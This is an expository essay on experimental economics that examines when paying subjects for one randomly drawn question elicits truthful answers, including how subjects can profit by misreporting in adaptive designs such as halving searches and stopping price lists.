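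Random set selection draws a surely identified set and pays the subject her revealed favourite from it. Random problem selection is the special case in which every set drawn is a question the experimenter asked. The main theorem shows that, under monotonicity alone, only random set selection rules are incentive compatible.

This is because, for each outcome of the draw, truthful answers must give the subject the best item she could receive by varying her answers. Otherwise some lie would get her a better item in that outcome, and a subject who thought the outcome almost certain would tell that lie without violating monotonicity. Since the payment depends only on her answers, truthful answers can always give her the best item only if they reveal which item that is. The items she could receive in that outcome therefore form a surely identified set.

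The theorem has two further conditions. The sets in the draw must together reveal the answer to every question, or the subject could lie on some question without affecting her payment. Contradictory answers, such as x over y, y over z and z over x, must never earn the same payment as a consistent set of answers, or she could give them without loss.

In most experiments, the questions overlap too little for the answers to reveal what a subject would choose from any other set, except sets with a single item. The experimenter can then only use random problem selection, perhaps with a fixed payment added to the draw, such as $10 if the die shows a seven. Paying for unasked questions becomes useful when a few answers settle many of them, as in a price list, and adaptive designs can take advantage of this.

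Some further payment rules work if subjects accept the stated probabilities as exact. With the three pairs above, drawing a pair at random gives the subject her favourite with probability 2/3 and her second choice with probability 1/3. Healy shows that probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 also work, even though no random draw of surely identified sets produces them. Reversing these two probabilities fails because the subject would gain by pretending that her second choice was her favourite.

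### The objection of Holt and of Karni and Safra

Random payment turns a series of simple choices into one large lottery, and a subject who evaluates that lottery as a whole may want to lie. Holt raised this problem in 1986. Let L be a coin flip that pays $0 or $3, and suppose a subject prefers $2 to L and L to $1. The experimenter asks her to choose between L and $1, and between L and $2, then picks one of the two questions at random and gives her what she chose.

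If she answers truthfully, she has a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of $2 and a 1/4 chance of $3. If she falsely claims to prefer $1 to L, she has equal chances of $1 and $2. A subject who maximises expected utility tells the truth, because she has a 1/2 chance of $2 either way and would otherwise rather receive L than $1.

Now suppose she follows rank-dependent utility instead, a model in which people treat the chance of winning at least a given prize as larger or smaller than it is. Let her value money at face value but weight a chance of 1/4 as 0.25, of 1/2 as 0.40 and of 3/4 as 0.55, with certainty still counting as 1. A lottery is worth its lowest prize, plus each step up to a higher prize multiplied by the weight on reaching it. So

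- L is worth 0.40 × 3 = 1.20, which is between $1 and $2, as required;
- telling the truth is worth 0.55 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.35;
- lying is worth 1 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.40.

She lies because a truthful answer leaves some chance of going home with nothing, and she highly values being certain of at least a dollar.

Karni and Safra extended the objection in 1987 to a common way of eliciting prices. The subject states a value for a lottery, and the experimenter draws a random price. The subject gets the price if it is at least her stated value, and otherwise she plays the lottery. Earlier experiments had found that people often chose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Karni and Safra showed that someone who violates expected utility might show this pattern while truly preferring the lottery she chose. They proved that such reversals are impossible in every experiment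 of this kind if and only if subjects maximise expected utility. According to Healy, many economists concluded that random problem selection also works only for subjects who maximise expected utility.

That conclusion also depends on the assumption that subjects reduce compound lotteries. This means that they multiply out the probabilities of a two-stage lottery and care only about the final chance of each prize. The subject in Holt's example did this when she combined the experimenter's draw with the coin flip inside L.

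Suppose instead that she evaluates each stage separately. She treats L as worth $1.20 wherever it appears, so truthful answers give her equal chances of $1.20 and $2, worth 1.20 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 1.52. The lie is still worth 1.40, so she now tells the truth, even though her probability weights have not changed. Economists use the term "isolation" for treating each question as if it stood alone, and it follows from monotonicity.

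Random problem selection does not require expected utility. Monotonicity and reduction together imply expected utility, so a subject who reduces compound lotteries and violates expected utility must also violate monotonicity, and only such a subject has a reason to lie. Healy lists several theories that depart from expected utility but preserve the incentive to tell the truth, including regret theory and the original version of prospect theory.

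### What the evidence shows

Healy cites an experiment by Halevy (2007) that bears on how many people combine the two traits. Halevy asked people to value a $2 bet on the colour of a marble drawn from each of four urns. The first urn held five red and five black marbles, and the mixture in the second was unknown. A preliminary draw determined the mixture in the other two. In the third urn, every composition was equally likely, and in the fourth, the marbles were either all red or all black. Anyone who reduces compound lotteries should value bets on the third and fourth urns the same as a bet on the first.

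| | Did not reduce compound lotteries | Reduced compound lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Valued the unknown urn differently from the known one | 77% | 1% |
| Valued the unknown and known urns equally | 6% | 16% |

The combination that is dangerous for experiments with unknown odds is in the top right corner, at 1 percent. This is encouraging, but it doesn't fully answer Holt. Holt's example has known odds and a subject who distorts them, and Halevy's classification does not measure that distortion. Halevy also paid for all four valuations, so the experiment may have had an incentive problem.

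A more direct test compares answers under random payment with answers to a single question that pays for certain. The results conflict. *Validated RIS* (Calford and Chakraborty, 2025) lists six earlier studies with results consistent with truthful answers, five with evidence against, and two with mixed findings. Many had small samples. *Experimental Evaluation of Random Incentive System under Ambiguity* (Aoyama and Hanaki, 2024) reports three experiments that suggest random payment works even when subjects don't know the odds. *Incentives* (Cox and Sadiraj) argues that economists widely use payment rules that are not incentive compatible, especially in experiments on risk.

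Part of the conflict may come from how experimenters display the questions. Seeing a second question can change how someone feels about the first, even if only the first one pays. A fair test therefore shows both groups the same questions and varies only the payment. Brown and Healy (2018) found that random payment is more likely to distort choices when all the questions appear together in a list than when each has its own screen. This is a problem for the usual price list, because people who see the whole table may treat it as one decision. Aoyama and Hanaki likewise suggest showing each choice separately.

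Calford and Chakraborty's design lets an experimenter check random payment within the same experiment. In part A, subjects answer many questions, knowing that one of them may count. They then learn whether part A or part B will determine their pay, with equal chances. Part B has one question, which repeats a question from part A, but subjects are not told in advance about the repetition. Half of the subjects answer it knowing that it will determine their pay, and the rest knowing that it won't.

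They ran the design online with 1,003 people, focusing on four questions. A separate group of 490 people answered just one of the four, which was certain to be paid. The table shows the share who chose the safer option in each of the three lottery questions and the share who answered the last question correctly. The random-payment figures are from the second time subjects saw a question in part A.

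| Question | Random payment | Certain payment in part B | No payment in part B | Only question asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for sure, or an 80% chance of $7 | 82% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| A 25% chance of receiving one's choice from the question above | 74% | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| A 25% chance of $5, or a 20% chance of $7 | 54% | 75% | 45% | 64% |
| Which picture has more black dots? | 61% | 84% | 49% | 79% |

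Random payment made no significant difference to the first two questions but a large difference to the last two. In the dot question, the correct answer paid $6 and the wrong one $1, so nobody had a reason to lie. People tried harder when the answer was certain to count, spending a median of 57 seconds instead of 20. Under random payment, part A had 24 questions and an even chance of being paid, so each question had a 1 in 48 chance of counting, and getting the dots right was worth only about 10 cents on average.

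Low effort may also explain much of the gap in the third lottery question, where unpaid answers split almost evenly and random payment moved choices in the same direction. But Calford and Chakraborty found signs that preferences matter too. They used separate questions to identify people who made the same choice whether or not a preliminary draw came before it, as monotonicity requires. These people were 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to answer consistently across the two parts.

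The first two questions in the table also test monotonicity, because the second only adds a preliminary draw to the first. In part A, 77 percent of people made the same choice in both. Roughly 80 percent of people repeat their answer when they see an identical lottery question again, so most of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency. But the share choosing the safer option fell by nine percentage points from the first question to the second, which random mistakes alone would not easily explain.

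This distortion can lead an experimenter who relies on random payment to overstate how often people violate expected utility. Expected utility implies that people should make the same choice in the first and third questions, because the third divides both chances of winning in the first by four. In the part A answers, 59 percent did. When Calford and Chakraborty replaced the third answer with the one from part B, for the people who had answered that question with certain payment, the figure rose to 69 percent.

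Guaranteed payment for a question is not a perfect benchmark, however. In the third question, 75 percent chose the safer option in part B, compared with 64 percent of those who saw no other question. The difference was not statistically significant, but with roughly 120 people in each group, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. On balance, the evidence supports random problem selection as a reasonable default for short experiments with separate screens, and gives more reason to worry about inattention than about strategic misreporting.

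### Which facts about a preference a subject can truthfully reveal

An experimenter might save time by asking directly for the fact she needs instead of inferring it from choices. Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021), in *Constrained preference elicitation*, studied when this is possible. They sort all possible rankings of the objects into groups, called types, and ask the subject to name her type. The types are elicitable if some payment rule makes the truthful report strictly better for the subject than any other, whatever her ranking and attitude to risk.

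Suppose the experimenter wants to know only whether x is the subject's favourite of x, y and z. No payment rule can guarantee a truthful answer. For example, if she pays x for "yes" and a 50-50 chance of y or z for "no", a cautious subject who likes y best and z least may say "yes" to avoid the risk of z. She can instead ask the subject to name the favourite and hand it over, but then she also learns whether a subject who rejects x prefers y or z.

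If we assume only monotonicity, types are elicitable exactly when they correspond to the possible answers to some list of choice questions. The proof is similar to the one for random set selection. For each outcome of the draw, a truthful subject must get her favourite from everything she could have received, so her type amounts to a list of favourites. Random problem selection can therefore reveal anything that is elicitable.

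This limits what an experimenter can ask about a preference parameter. Suppose the experimenter asks only "Does your certainty equivalent for the coin flip lie between 20 and 30 cents?" and pays 20 cents, 30 cents or the flip. For some draw, "yes" and "no" must lead to different payments.

- If one pays 20 cents and the other 30, everyone wants the 30, whatever the truth.
- If one pays 20 cents and the other the flip, the flip must go with "yes", because a subject in the range prefers it. But a subject whose certainty equivalent is above 30 cents also prefers the flip, so she would say "yes" too.
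- If one pays 30 cents and the other the flip, the 30 cents must go with "yes". A subject whose certainty equivalent is below 20 cents would then say "yes" as well.

The experimenter has to ask subjects to choose between 20 cents and the coin flip, and also between 30 cents and the flip. If a subject's value for the flip is outside this range, the experimenter therefore also learns whether it is below or above it.

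Asking for less information can make truthful elicitation harder. An experimenter can always elicit a subject's complete ranking by drawing a random pair of items and giving the subject whichever one she ranked higher. But a yes-or-no fact about her preferences can be elicited only if a single choice between two objects reveals it. As Azrieli and colleagues point out, this rules out most direct questions about whether someone's preferences satisfy an axiom, such as those behind expected utility, so the experimenter must collect choices and check them against the axiom.

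Exact, known probabilities again let the experimenter learn more. To find the subject's least preferred of three objects, the experimenter can ask her to name it and then toss a fair coin between the other two. Naming a different object would replace a better prize with the worst one. This works only if she believes the coin is exactly fair. If she thinks one side is slightly more likely, she may misreport to put a prize she loves on that side.

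If the experimenter doesn't mind learning more than she needs, she can look for the smallest list of questions that reveals every subject's type. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, describes a solution by Healy and Leo (2026). Call two rankings neighbours if they differ only in the order of two adjacent objects. A list reveals every subject's type exactly when it separates every pair of neighbouring rankings that belong to different types, so the experimenter can search for the smallest list that does this.

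Kumar studies the stricter case in which the experimenter must learn the type and nothing else, perhaps to protect the subject's privacy, and gives a complete test for when this is possible. One application is a survey that asks for an unranked shortlist of products the subject prefers to an outside option, such as receiving no product. A subject can truthfully report her favourite acceptable product, or all the acceptable ones. But with m products, no payment rule that relies on monotonicity alone can elicit just her best k acceptable products when 1 < k < m.

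For example, suppose the subject finds three products, a, b and c, all acceptable, and the survey asks for her best two. Someone who ranks them a, b, c should report {a, b}, and someone who ranks them a, c, b should report {a, c}. To tell these two people apart, the experimenter needs a question that offers b and c but not a, since both would choose a whenever it is offered. But that question also separates someone who ranks them b, c, a from someone who ranks them c, b, a. Both should report {b, c}, so the experimenter learns which of the two they prefer, which the shortlist was supposed to leave out.

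Kumar notes that the result does not carry over to lotteries with known probabilities. In this example, the experimenter could give each listed product a probability of exactly 1/2 and assign any unused probability to the outside option. A subject then does best by listing her top two products, or only those she would accept if there are fewer than two.

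## How a subject can gain by answering untruthfully

The proof for fixed questions assumes that the subject faces the same menus whether or not she lies. But if her first answer determines the second menu, she may do better by lying. If the experimenter draws the first question, the lie still leaves her with an option she likes less. If the experimenter draws the second, she gets her favourite option from the second menu, and lying may have led to a menu with a better one. *Prince* (Johnson, Baillon and colleagues, 2021) credits Harrison with first raising this problem in 1986.

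The proof still applies to the last question, because no later menu depends on the answer to it. A strategic subject therefore answers that question truthfully and lies only on earlier ones. In each example below, only her first answer is false.

### Naming the best, then the best of the rest

In an example from Healy, an experimenter wants to know how a subject ranks three objects, a, b and c. She asks for the subject's favourite, removes it, and asks which of the other two the subject prefers. The two answers reveal the whole ranking, and she pays the subject based on one of them, chosen at random.

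Suppose the subject prefers a to b and b to c. If she names b first, a stays on the menu and she can pick it in the second question.

| Question drawn | Payment if she names a, then b | Payment if she names b, then a |
|---|---|---|
| Best of a, b and c | a | b |
| Best of the remaining two | b | a |

If the two questions are equally likely to be paid, she has a 50 percent chance of a and a 50 percent chance of b whether she lies or tells the truth, so she loses nothing by lying. If the second question has a 60 percent chance of being the paid one, telling the truth gives her a 40 percent chance of a, while lying gives her a 60 percent chance. Any subject with this ranking then prefers to lie, whatever her attitude to risk. If the first question is more likely to be paid, telling the truth is strictly better than any lie.

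Whether she answers truthfully therefore depends on what she believes about the draw. If the questions were fixed, it would be in her interest to tell the truth even if she suspected that the draw was biased. Here, a slight suspicion that the second question is drawn more often is enough to make her lie. The experimenter would then record b as her favourite and a as her second choice, and would see nothing unusual in the two answers.

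### A halving search from $1 to $7

For example, a lottery that pays $8 with probability 3/8 and nothing otherwise is worth $3 to a risk-neutral subject. The experimenter runs a binary search over sure amounts from $1 to $7, asking the subject three times to choose between the lottery and a sure amount, and pays for one of the three choices at random. Echenique and Prasad describe this search without dollar amounts and assume that an indifferent subject takes the sure amount.

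A truthful subject takes $4 over the lottery, the lottery over $2, and $3 over the lottery. Counting the lottery as $3, her payments are worth $4, $3 and $3, an average of $3.33. Suppose she instead answers as if her certainty equivalent were $5. She turns down the $4, so the search moves up to $6 and then down to $5, and she takes both. Her payments are worth $3, $6 and $5, an average of $4.67. The table gives the result of every consistent way of answering, again counting the lottery as $3.

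| Certainty equivalent she pretends to have | Sure amounts offered | What she chooses | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4, $2, $1 | $4, $2, $1 | $2.33 |
| $2 | $4, $2, $1 | $4, $2, lottery | $3.00 |
| $3 (the truth) | $4, $2, $3 | $4, lottery, $3 | $3.33 |
| $4 | $4, $2, $3 | $4, lottery, lottery | $3.33 |
| $5 | $4, $6, $5 | lottery, $6, $5 | $4.67 |
| $6 | $4, $6, $5 | lottery, $6, lottery | $4.00 |
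| $7 | $4, $6, $7 | lottery, lottery, $7 | $4.33 |
| More than $7 | $4, $6, $7 | lottery, lottery, lottery | $3.00 |

The subject does best by answering as a $5 type would, which raises her expected earnings by 40 percent. Exaggerating further is worse for her because she then has to turn down a second sure amount that she would like to have.

The experimenter concludes that the subject's certainty equivalent lies between $4 and $5. With the utility function x^s, a certainty equivalent of x implies s = ln(3/8)/ln(x/8), so the experimenter estimates that s is between 1.42 and 2.09 and classifies the subject as risk-seeking, although she is risk-neutral. Truthful answers would have given an estimate between 0.71 and 1.

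The same lie is best for every subject with s between 0.25 and 1.3, whose certainty equivalents range from about 16 cents to $3.76. Someone with s = 0.5, for example, values the lottery at only $1.13, but she too gains most by turning down the $4 and then taking the $6 and the $5. If all these subjects answered strategically, the experimenter would conclude that they all like risk to the same degree. A price list whose offers rise step by step also rewards exaggeration, but the experimenter can sometimes infer the true answer from the exaggerated one. That is impossible here because subjects with very different preferences give the same three answers. Echenique and Prasad consider it unclear whether a direct change to the scheme can make paying for a random question incentive compatible in a halving search.

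A larger sample would not remove the bias, since the lies all shift the estimates in the same direction. The bias could also create false differences between groups if only some subjects notice the opportunity to lie. For example, if people who reason well are more likely to notice it, a halving search would make them look more tolerant of risk even if their preferences were the same as everyone else's. But strategic answers probably do not fully explain the link between reasoning scores and risk tolerance in Chapman and colleagues' survey, because consistent respondents also showed that link in ordinary price lists.

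### Dividing a budget between two outcomes

Some adaptive experiments use convex budgets, which let the subject divide a budget between two payoffs. *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design* (Imai and Camerer, 2016) is an example. Echenique and Prasad use a simple version, meant to measure a belief, to show how a subject can gain by answering untruthfully.

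Suppose the experimenter wants to know how likely the subject thinks it is to rain tomorrow. Let α1 and α2 be her probabilities of rain and of a dry day. She has $1 to spend on two kinds of ticket. One costs p1 and pays $1 if it rains, and the other costs p2 and pays $1 if it stays dry. Her dollar can therefore buy a payment of 1/p1 dollars if it rains or 1/p2 dollars if it stays dry, or she can split it between the two. If she is risk-neutral, she spends it all on rain when α1/p1 is greater than α2/p2, and all on a dry day when it is smaller.

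Both prices start at 1, so the subject's first choice shows which outcome she thinks is likelier. The experimenter then makes that outcome relatively more expensive, to find out how much likelier she thinks it is. If she bets on a dry day, the next prices are 2/3 for rain and 4/3 for dry. If she bets on rain, these prices are reversed. The experimenter pays for one of the two choices, picked at random.

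Take a subject who thinks a dry day is at least twice as likely as rain, so that α1/α2 is at most 1/2. If she answers truthfully, she buys $1 for a dry day in the first round. In the second round she still bets on a dry day, but her dollar now buys only 75 cents. Her expected payment is

(1/2) × (α2 + (3/4)α2) = (7/8)α2.

If she first bets on rain, she gets $1 if it rains. A dry day then becomes cheap, and in the second round her dollar buys $1.50 for that outcome. Her expected payment is

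(1/2) × (α1 + (3/2)α2).

The lie is better when α1 + (3/2)α2 > (7/4)α2, which simplifies to α1/α2 > 1/4. Among the subjects considered here, those with a ratio between 1/4 and 1/2 therefore gain from the lie.

With beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7, the ratio is 0.43. She expects to earn 7/8 × 0.7 = 0.6125, or about 61 cents, by answering truthfully and (0.3 + 1.05)/2 = 0.675, or 67.5 cents, by lying, which is about 10 percent more. If she lies, her first choice implies that she thinks rain is more likely than a dry day, and her second implies that she thinks it is less than twice as likely. The experimenter concludes that her probability of rain is between 1/2 and 2/3, when it is actually 0.3.

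Echenique and Prasad limit the ratio to 1/2 to keep the calculation short, but lying also pays for ratios between 1/2 and 1. A truthful subject in that range switches to rain in the second round, because that bet is cheap, and expects to earn (1/2) × (α2 + (3/2)α1). Lying earns more whenever α1 is less than α2. So anyone who thinks the chance of rain is between 20 and 50 percent gains by first betting on rain, and by symmetry anyone who thinks it is between 50 and 80 percent gains by first betting on a dry day. If they all did so, the experimenter would be wrong about which outcome each of them thinks likelier. If the experimenter paid only for the second choice, everyone except people who think the two outcomes equally likely would gain by lying.

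The prices in this example always add up to 2, so the subject can guarantee herself 50 cents in every round by buying equal amounts for both outcomes. But a round can still be better or worse for her depending on the price of the outcome she wants to bet on, and the first answer determines that price.

### When a lie pays

In all these cases, the subject hides how much she wants something that the experimenter may offer later. By not naming a, she keeps it on the menu. Turning down $4 leads to higher offers, and betting on rain makes a dry-day payoff cheaper. An experimenter who knows the procedure can therefore predict the direction of the bias, because the answers understate how much the subject likes whatever she is trying to get on better terms.

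A lie is profitable if the expected improvement in later questions exceeds the expected loss in the current one. In the halving search, turning down $4 costs the subject $1 if the experimenter pays for that question, but raises the value of the other two by $3 and $2. Each question has a 1 in 3 chance of being the paid one, so she gains ($3 + $2 - $1)/3 = $1.33 on average. Such a gain requires that the value of later questions depends on her answer, that she can predict roughly how, and that the experimenter sometimes pays for them.

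The gain from answering untruthfully may be small. Ray calculated the most that a subject who cares only about expected value could gain in a ten-question version of the BROAD experiment. This subject was assumed to know in advance which questions would follow every possible answer, so she could pick the best of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers. She earned only 8 percent more than a subject who chose the better lottery each time. Ray argues that the gain is usually limited because a subject who lies must accept the worse lottery on that question and, late in the experiment, few questions remain to benefit from the lie. This argument does not hold for every design. The halving search has only three questions, but a subject can gain 40 percent because one false answer moves the other two to much higher amounts.

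Ray also expects the estimates to remain usable despite some lying, since a subject who lies on the first three of ten questions would answer the other seven truthfully. That is plausible for a Bayesian method but not for a halving search, which cannot undo an early false answer.

Subjects can easily predict later questions that follow a visible pattern, but they have a hard time when a computer picks the questions from thousands of possibilities. The first question in Ray's experiment offered two lotteries. One had a 90 percent chance of losing $10 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10. The other had a 50 percent chance of losing $20, a 49 percent chance of winning $5 and a 1 percent chance of winning $50. The second loses 95 cents less on average, but it is hard to see which choice would lead to better questions later.

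Johnson and colleagues agree that subjects can hardly manipulate such algorithms in practice. But they point out that the algorithms' complexity also prevents subjects from checking that honesty is in their interest, so subjects have to trust the experimenter. Some may also wrongly believe that they can influence the questions. These subjects may lose money by lying, and the experimenter still gets false answers.

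The tradeoff method, which Johnson and colleagues use to measure utility, is at the other extreme. Each answer becomes a prize in the next question, and their subjects had to copy it there themselves. In a simplified version, the subject names the prize X that makes a coin flip for X or $2 as good to her as a coin flip for $10 or $6. If she is risk-neutral, her truthful answer is $14, and the next question then contains a coin flip for $14 or $6, which is worth $10 to her. If she says $30 instead, that coin flip is for $30 or $6 and is worth $18 to her.

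If she answers the next two questions honestly, she says $34 and then $38. The method treats the steps between successive answers as equal gains in utility, so the experimenter would infer that she values going from $10 to $30 the same as going from $30 to $34. She would appear to value extra dollars more the more she already has, as people who like risk typically do.

The third requirement is payment for later questions, so one remedy, which Ray proposes, is to pay for early questions more often. In the ranking example, this works as soon as the first question is more likely to be paid than the second. In the halving search, if the other two questions have equal chances, the first must have at least a 5 in 7 chance of being paid before the subject who values the lottery at $3 stops gaining from a lie. Some subjects would still gain. A risk-neutral subject who values a similar lottery at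 $3.99 gives up only one cent by turning down $4, and the lie still brings her offers of $6 and $5. To remove the gain for all such subjects, the experimenter would have to stop paying for the later questions altogether, and then nobody would have a reason to answer them carefully. Ray acknowledges that paying mostly for early questions weakens the incentive to answer the rest truthfully.

A subject can also gain from a false answer when the menus stay the same but her choice affects what she learns. In Healy's example, one player proposes either to split $10 equally or to keep $9, and the other player can reject only the unequal split. A proposer who plays twice may prefer the equal split but propose keeping $9 the first time to find out whether the other player accepts. Healy's solution is to ask the other player beforehand whether they would accept the unequal split, and to tell the proposer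 the answer whichever split she chooses, so that she learns nothing extra by proposing the unequal one.

### Why shuffling the questions does not help

Experimenters often shuffle a fixed set of questions so that the order doesn't affect the results. In an adaptive experiment, shuffling cannot remove the incentive to lie, because the subject's answers determine which questions she is asked, and therefore which ones she can be paid for.

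For example, the experimenter could start the search at a random amount and then choose at random among the questions that are still informative. Suppose the first offer is $5. If the subject who values the lottery at $3 takes it, only offers of $1 to $4 remain informative, and her payments average at most $3.75 in any order. If she lies and turns down the $5, only $6 and $7 remain informative. She then averages $4.50 if the next offer is $6, which ends the search, and $5.33 if it is $7 followed by $6, so she gains by lying whatever order the offers come in.

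The experimenter could also switch randomly between searches for two different lotteries. This makes the pattern harder for the subject to notice, but the subject can still gain from the lie in each search, just as if that search were run alone.

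## Recovering the truth from strategic answers in a price list

If subjects exaggerate predictably, and those with different preferences still give different answers, an experimenter can work backwards from each answer to the preference behind it without having to prevent the exaggeration. Economists call this the structural method and often use it to infer from bids how much bidders value an object. Echenique and Prasad apply it to a price list whose offers rise until the subject accepts one.

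### Why subjects wait too long

The experimenter offers sure amounts x_1, x_2, ..., x_n, rising in equal steps to the lottery's top prize. Each time, the subject chooses between the offer and the lottery. The list ends as soon as she takes an offer, so the experimenter doesn't have to ask about the larger amounts.

Suppose she accepts in row t and the experimenter draws one of the t questions for payment. She turned down the first t - 1 offers, so any of those rows gives her the lottery, and only the last one gives her a sure amount. If p_t is the chance of drawing that last row and x is her certainty equivalent, her expected utility is

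p_t u(x_t) + (1 - p_t) u(x),

because the lottery is worth u(x) to her. When every question is equally likely to count, p_t = 1/t.

Compared with playing the lottery, a subject gains p_t (u(x_t) - u(x)). A truthful subject takes the first offer that is at least as good as the lottery, so u(x_t) - u(x) is small, and it is zero if the offer exactly equals her certainty equivalent. Waiting for a later offer makes this difference larger and p_t smaller. A subject whose certainty equivalent falls exactly on a row therefore gains by waiting at least one more row, unless she is already at the last one.

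The coin flip for $0 or $1 has a certainty equivalent of 25 cents for the subject with s = 0.5. If she truthfully stops at 30 cents in a ten-row list with steps of 10 cents, she has a 1/3 chance of 30 cents and a 2/3 chance of the flip, which together are worth as much to her as a sure 26.6 cents. Stopping at 50 cents is worth 29.3 cents, and stopping at $1 is worth 30.3 cents. She gains by stopping later than is truthful, so the stopping list lacks the simple incentives that Andersen and colleagues count among the main advantages of ordinary price lists.

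### Who can be told apart under the usual payment rule

Echenique and Prasad argue that the best stopping point rises strictly with s, so the experimenter can undo the exaggeration. Someone with a higher s values the flip more, so she loses less when waiting lowers her chance of the sure amount. Over the range where she might stop, an extra cent also adds more to her utility. The argument holds when her best stopping point lies inside the list, but under the usual payment rule that point often lies outside it.

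On a fine list from 0 to $1, the row number is proportional to the amount offered, so p_t = 1/t makes the gain from stopping at x proportional to (x^s - 1/2)/x. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x^s = 1/(2(1 - s)).

For s below 1/2, this has a solution below $1. At s = 1/2 the solution is exactly $1, and for higher s the gain is still rising at the end of the list.

| s | Certainty equivalent | Best stopping point | Value of s if the experimenter takes the answer at face value |
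|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 cents | 20 cents | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 18 cents | 63 cents | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 25 cents | $1 | no finite value |

A subject with s = 0.4 is clearly risk-averse, but her answer, taken at face value, makes her look fond of risk. The formula recovers her true s, because among these strategic subjects only someone with s = 0.4 stops at 63 cents. It cannot determine s for a subject who goes to the end, who might have s = 0.5 and avoid risk or s = 2 and seek it. This group could be large. In Holt and Laury's experiment, about 60 percent of subjects made five or fewer safe choices for small cash prizes, which puts their s above 0.59. If they chose strategically on the stopping list, they would all go to the end.

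### A condition that keeps the exaggeration small

Echenique and Prasad's formal result avoids this pile-up by making the chance of receiving the sure amount fall much faster. Let ℓ be the step between rows and M the largest difference in utility between the lottery's best and worst prizes for any subject. Let K be a minimum slope, so that two amounts a distance d apart always differ in utility by more than Kd. The condition is

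p_(t+1) < (Kℓ / 2M) p_t.

They also assume that the utility functions come from a known family in which each certainty equivalent belongs to exactly one function. Under these assumptions, a subject whose certainty equivalent is exactly x_t, for any row but the last, will stop at x_(t+1) (Proposition 3.1).

The proof shows that no two of these subjects stop at the same row. Suppose Ann's certainty equivalent is in row 5 and Beth's is in row 3, and both stop at row 8. Stopping at row 5, where the offer is already two steps better than the lottery for Beth, would gain her more than 2Kℓ times p_5. Waiting until row 8 gains her at most M times p_8. Since p_8 is below p_6, and the condition makes p_6 smaller than Kℓ/2M times p_5, waiting gains her less than a quarter of what stopping at row 5 would. Because everyone overstates and no two people share a row, the subject whose certainty equivalent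 is in row n - 1 must stop at row n. The subject in row n - 2 must then stop at row n - 1, and so on down the list, so everyone stops exactly one row too high.

Most certainty equivalents fall between rows. Under Theorem 3.3, which also covers these cases, a subject who stops at x_(t+1) has a certainty equivalent between x_(t-1) and x_(t+1). To see why, we can consider a subject whose certainty equivalent is above x_(t-1) and no higher than x_t.

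- Stopping before row t gives her a chance of an amount she likes less than the lottery.
- Stopping at row t + 1 gives her an amount at least one full step above her certainty equivalent, so she gains more than p_(t+1) Kℓ.
- Stopping any later gains her at most p_(t+2) M, which the condition keeps below half of that.

She therefore stops either on time, at row t, or one row late. An experimenter who takes the row before the one where she stops as her certainty equivalent is off by less than one step.

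Echenique and Prasad's proof of the theorem is longer and has a gap. They show that if one subject overstates by at most one row, so does anyone with a slightly lower certainty equivalent, and they repeat this step to cover all subjects. How far each step reaches depends on the smallest difference in payoff between two reports, taken over all subjects. That difference is zero, because some subject between those who stop on time and those who stop a row late is indifferent between the two, so the step cannot extend the result to anyone else. The proof also assumes that people with higher certainty equivalents get more utility from every amount. With utility x^s, they get less from amounts between 0 and $1. For example, 25 cents has a utility of 0.5 at s = 0.5 but only 0.25 at s = 1. The direct argument above needs neither the step nor the assumption, so the theorem holds, and would hold even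 with M in place of 2M in the condition.

The definition of K also needs correcting. Echenique and Prasad define it, in both the preprint and the published version, as the largest of the minimum slopes in the family of utility functions. The proofs need the smallest, because they apply the slope to whichever subject might be tempted to wait. For x^s with s at most 1, the curve between $0 and $1 is flattest at $1, where its slope is s, so K is the lowest s that the experimenter allows for. In their example, s can take any value between 0 and 1, which makes K zero, and no positive probabilities can satisfy the condition. The experimenter therefore has to rule out extremely risk-averse subjects in advance, for example by assuming that s is at least 0.1.

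### From hundreds of questions to eight

To keep the error to at most e, Echenique and Prasad space the rows no more than e/2 apart. The number of rows is then proportional to 1/e, and a subject may have to go through most of them. Measuring the certainty equivalent of the $1 coin flip to within a cent takes 200 rows.

A halving search cuts this to eight questions, and in general to a number that grows with log(1/e). The experimenter infers from the answers the first row the subject claims to accept, and pays as if the stopping list had ended there, giving the sure amount with probability p_t and the lottery otherwise. The subject's payment depends only on the row she claims, so the best row to claim is the same as before, and Theorem 3.3 still applies. Paying for a random question instead would bring back the incentive to steer the search.

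The rule has to use the claimed row, which may differ from the row in the last question. In the earlier search from $1 to $7, a subject who pretends to value the lottery at $4 takes the $4, then turns down $2 and $3. The last question is about $3, but the rule must base the payment on $4.

### What the condition costs

Utility rises by more than K per dollar over the whole range of the list, so K times that range cannot exceed M. Therefore Kℓ/2M is at most 1/(2n), and each payment probability must be less than 1/(2n) of the one before. The usual rule, p_t = 1/t, does not meet this condition, because each probability is at least 1/2 of the one before.

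With ten rows, each probability is at most a twentieth of the previous one, and the last is about 2 trillionths of the first. With the 200 rows needed for one-cent accuracy, the last probability has more than 500 zeros after the decimal point. No experimenter could meaningfully carry out such a draw, and a subject who reached the upper rows would know she was getting the coin flip whatever she said.

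The incentives become very weak long before the last row. With ten rows, if p_1 is 1 and each later probability is a twentieth of the one before, which is slightly higher than the theorem permits, the subject with s = 0.5 does best by stopping at 30 cents, as the experimenter would like. But stopping there is worth only about a hundredth of a cent more to her than turning down every offer. Halving shortens the experiment but doesn't strengthen the incentives, because it uses the same probabilities.

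The condition is sufficient for the experimenter to recover the truth but not necessary, since the usual rule violates it and still separates everyone with s below 1/2 on a fine list. Other rules do much better. For example, the experimenter could draw an amount uniformly between $0 and $1, pay the subject the amount she accepted if it is below the draw, and give her the coin flip otherwise. The chance of receiving an accepted amount x is then 1 - x. Accepting $1 leaves no chance of getting it, so nobody goes to the end, and the best stopping point rises strictly with s for every positive s.

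| s | Certainty equivalent | Best stopping point when p = 1/t | Best stopping point when p = 1 - x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 cents | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| 0.4 | 18 cents | 63 cents | 53 cents |
| 0.5 | 25 cents | $1 | 59 cents |
| 1 | 50 cents | $1 | 75 cents |
| 2 | 71 cents | $1 | 86 cents |

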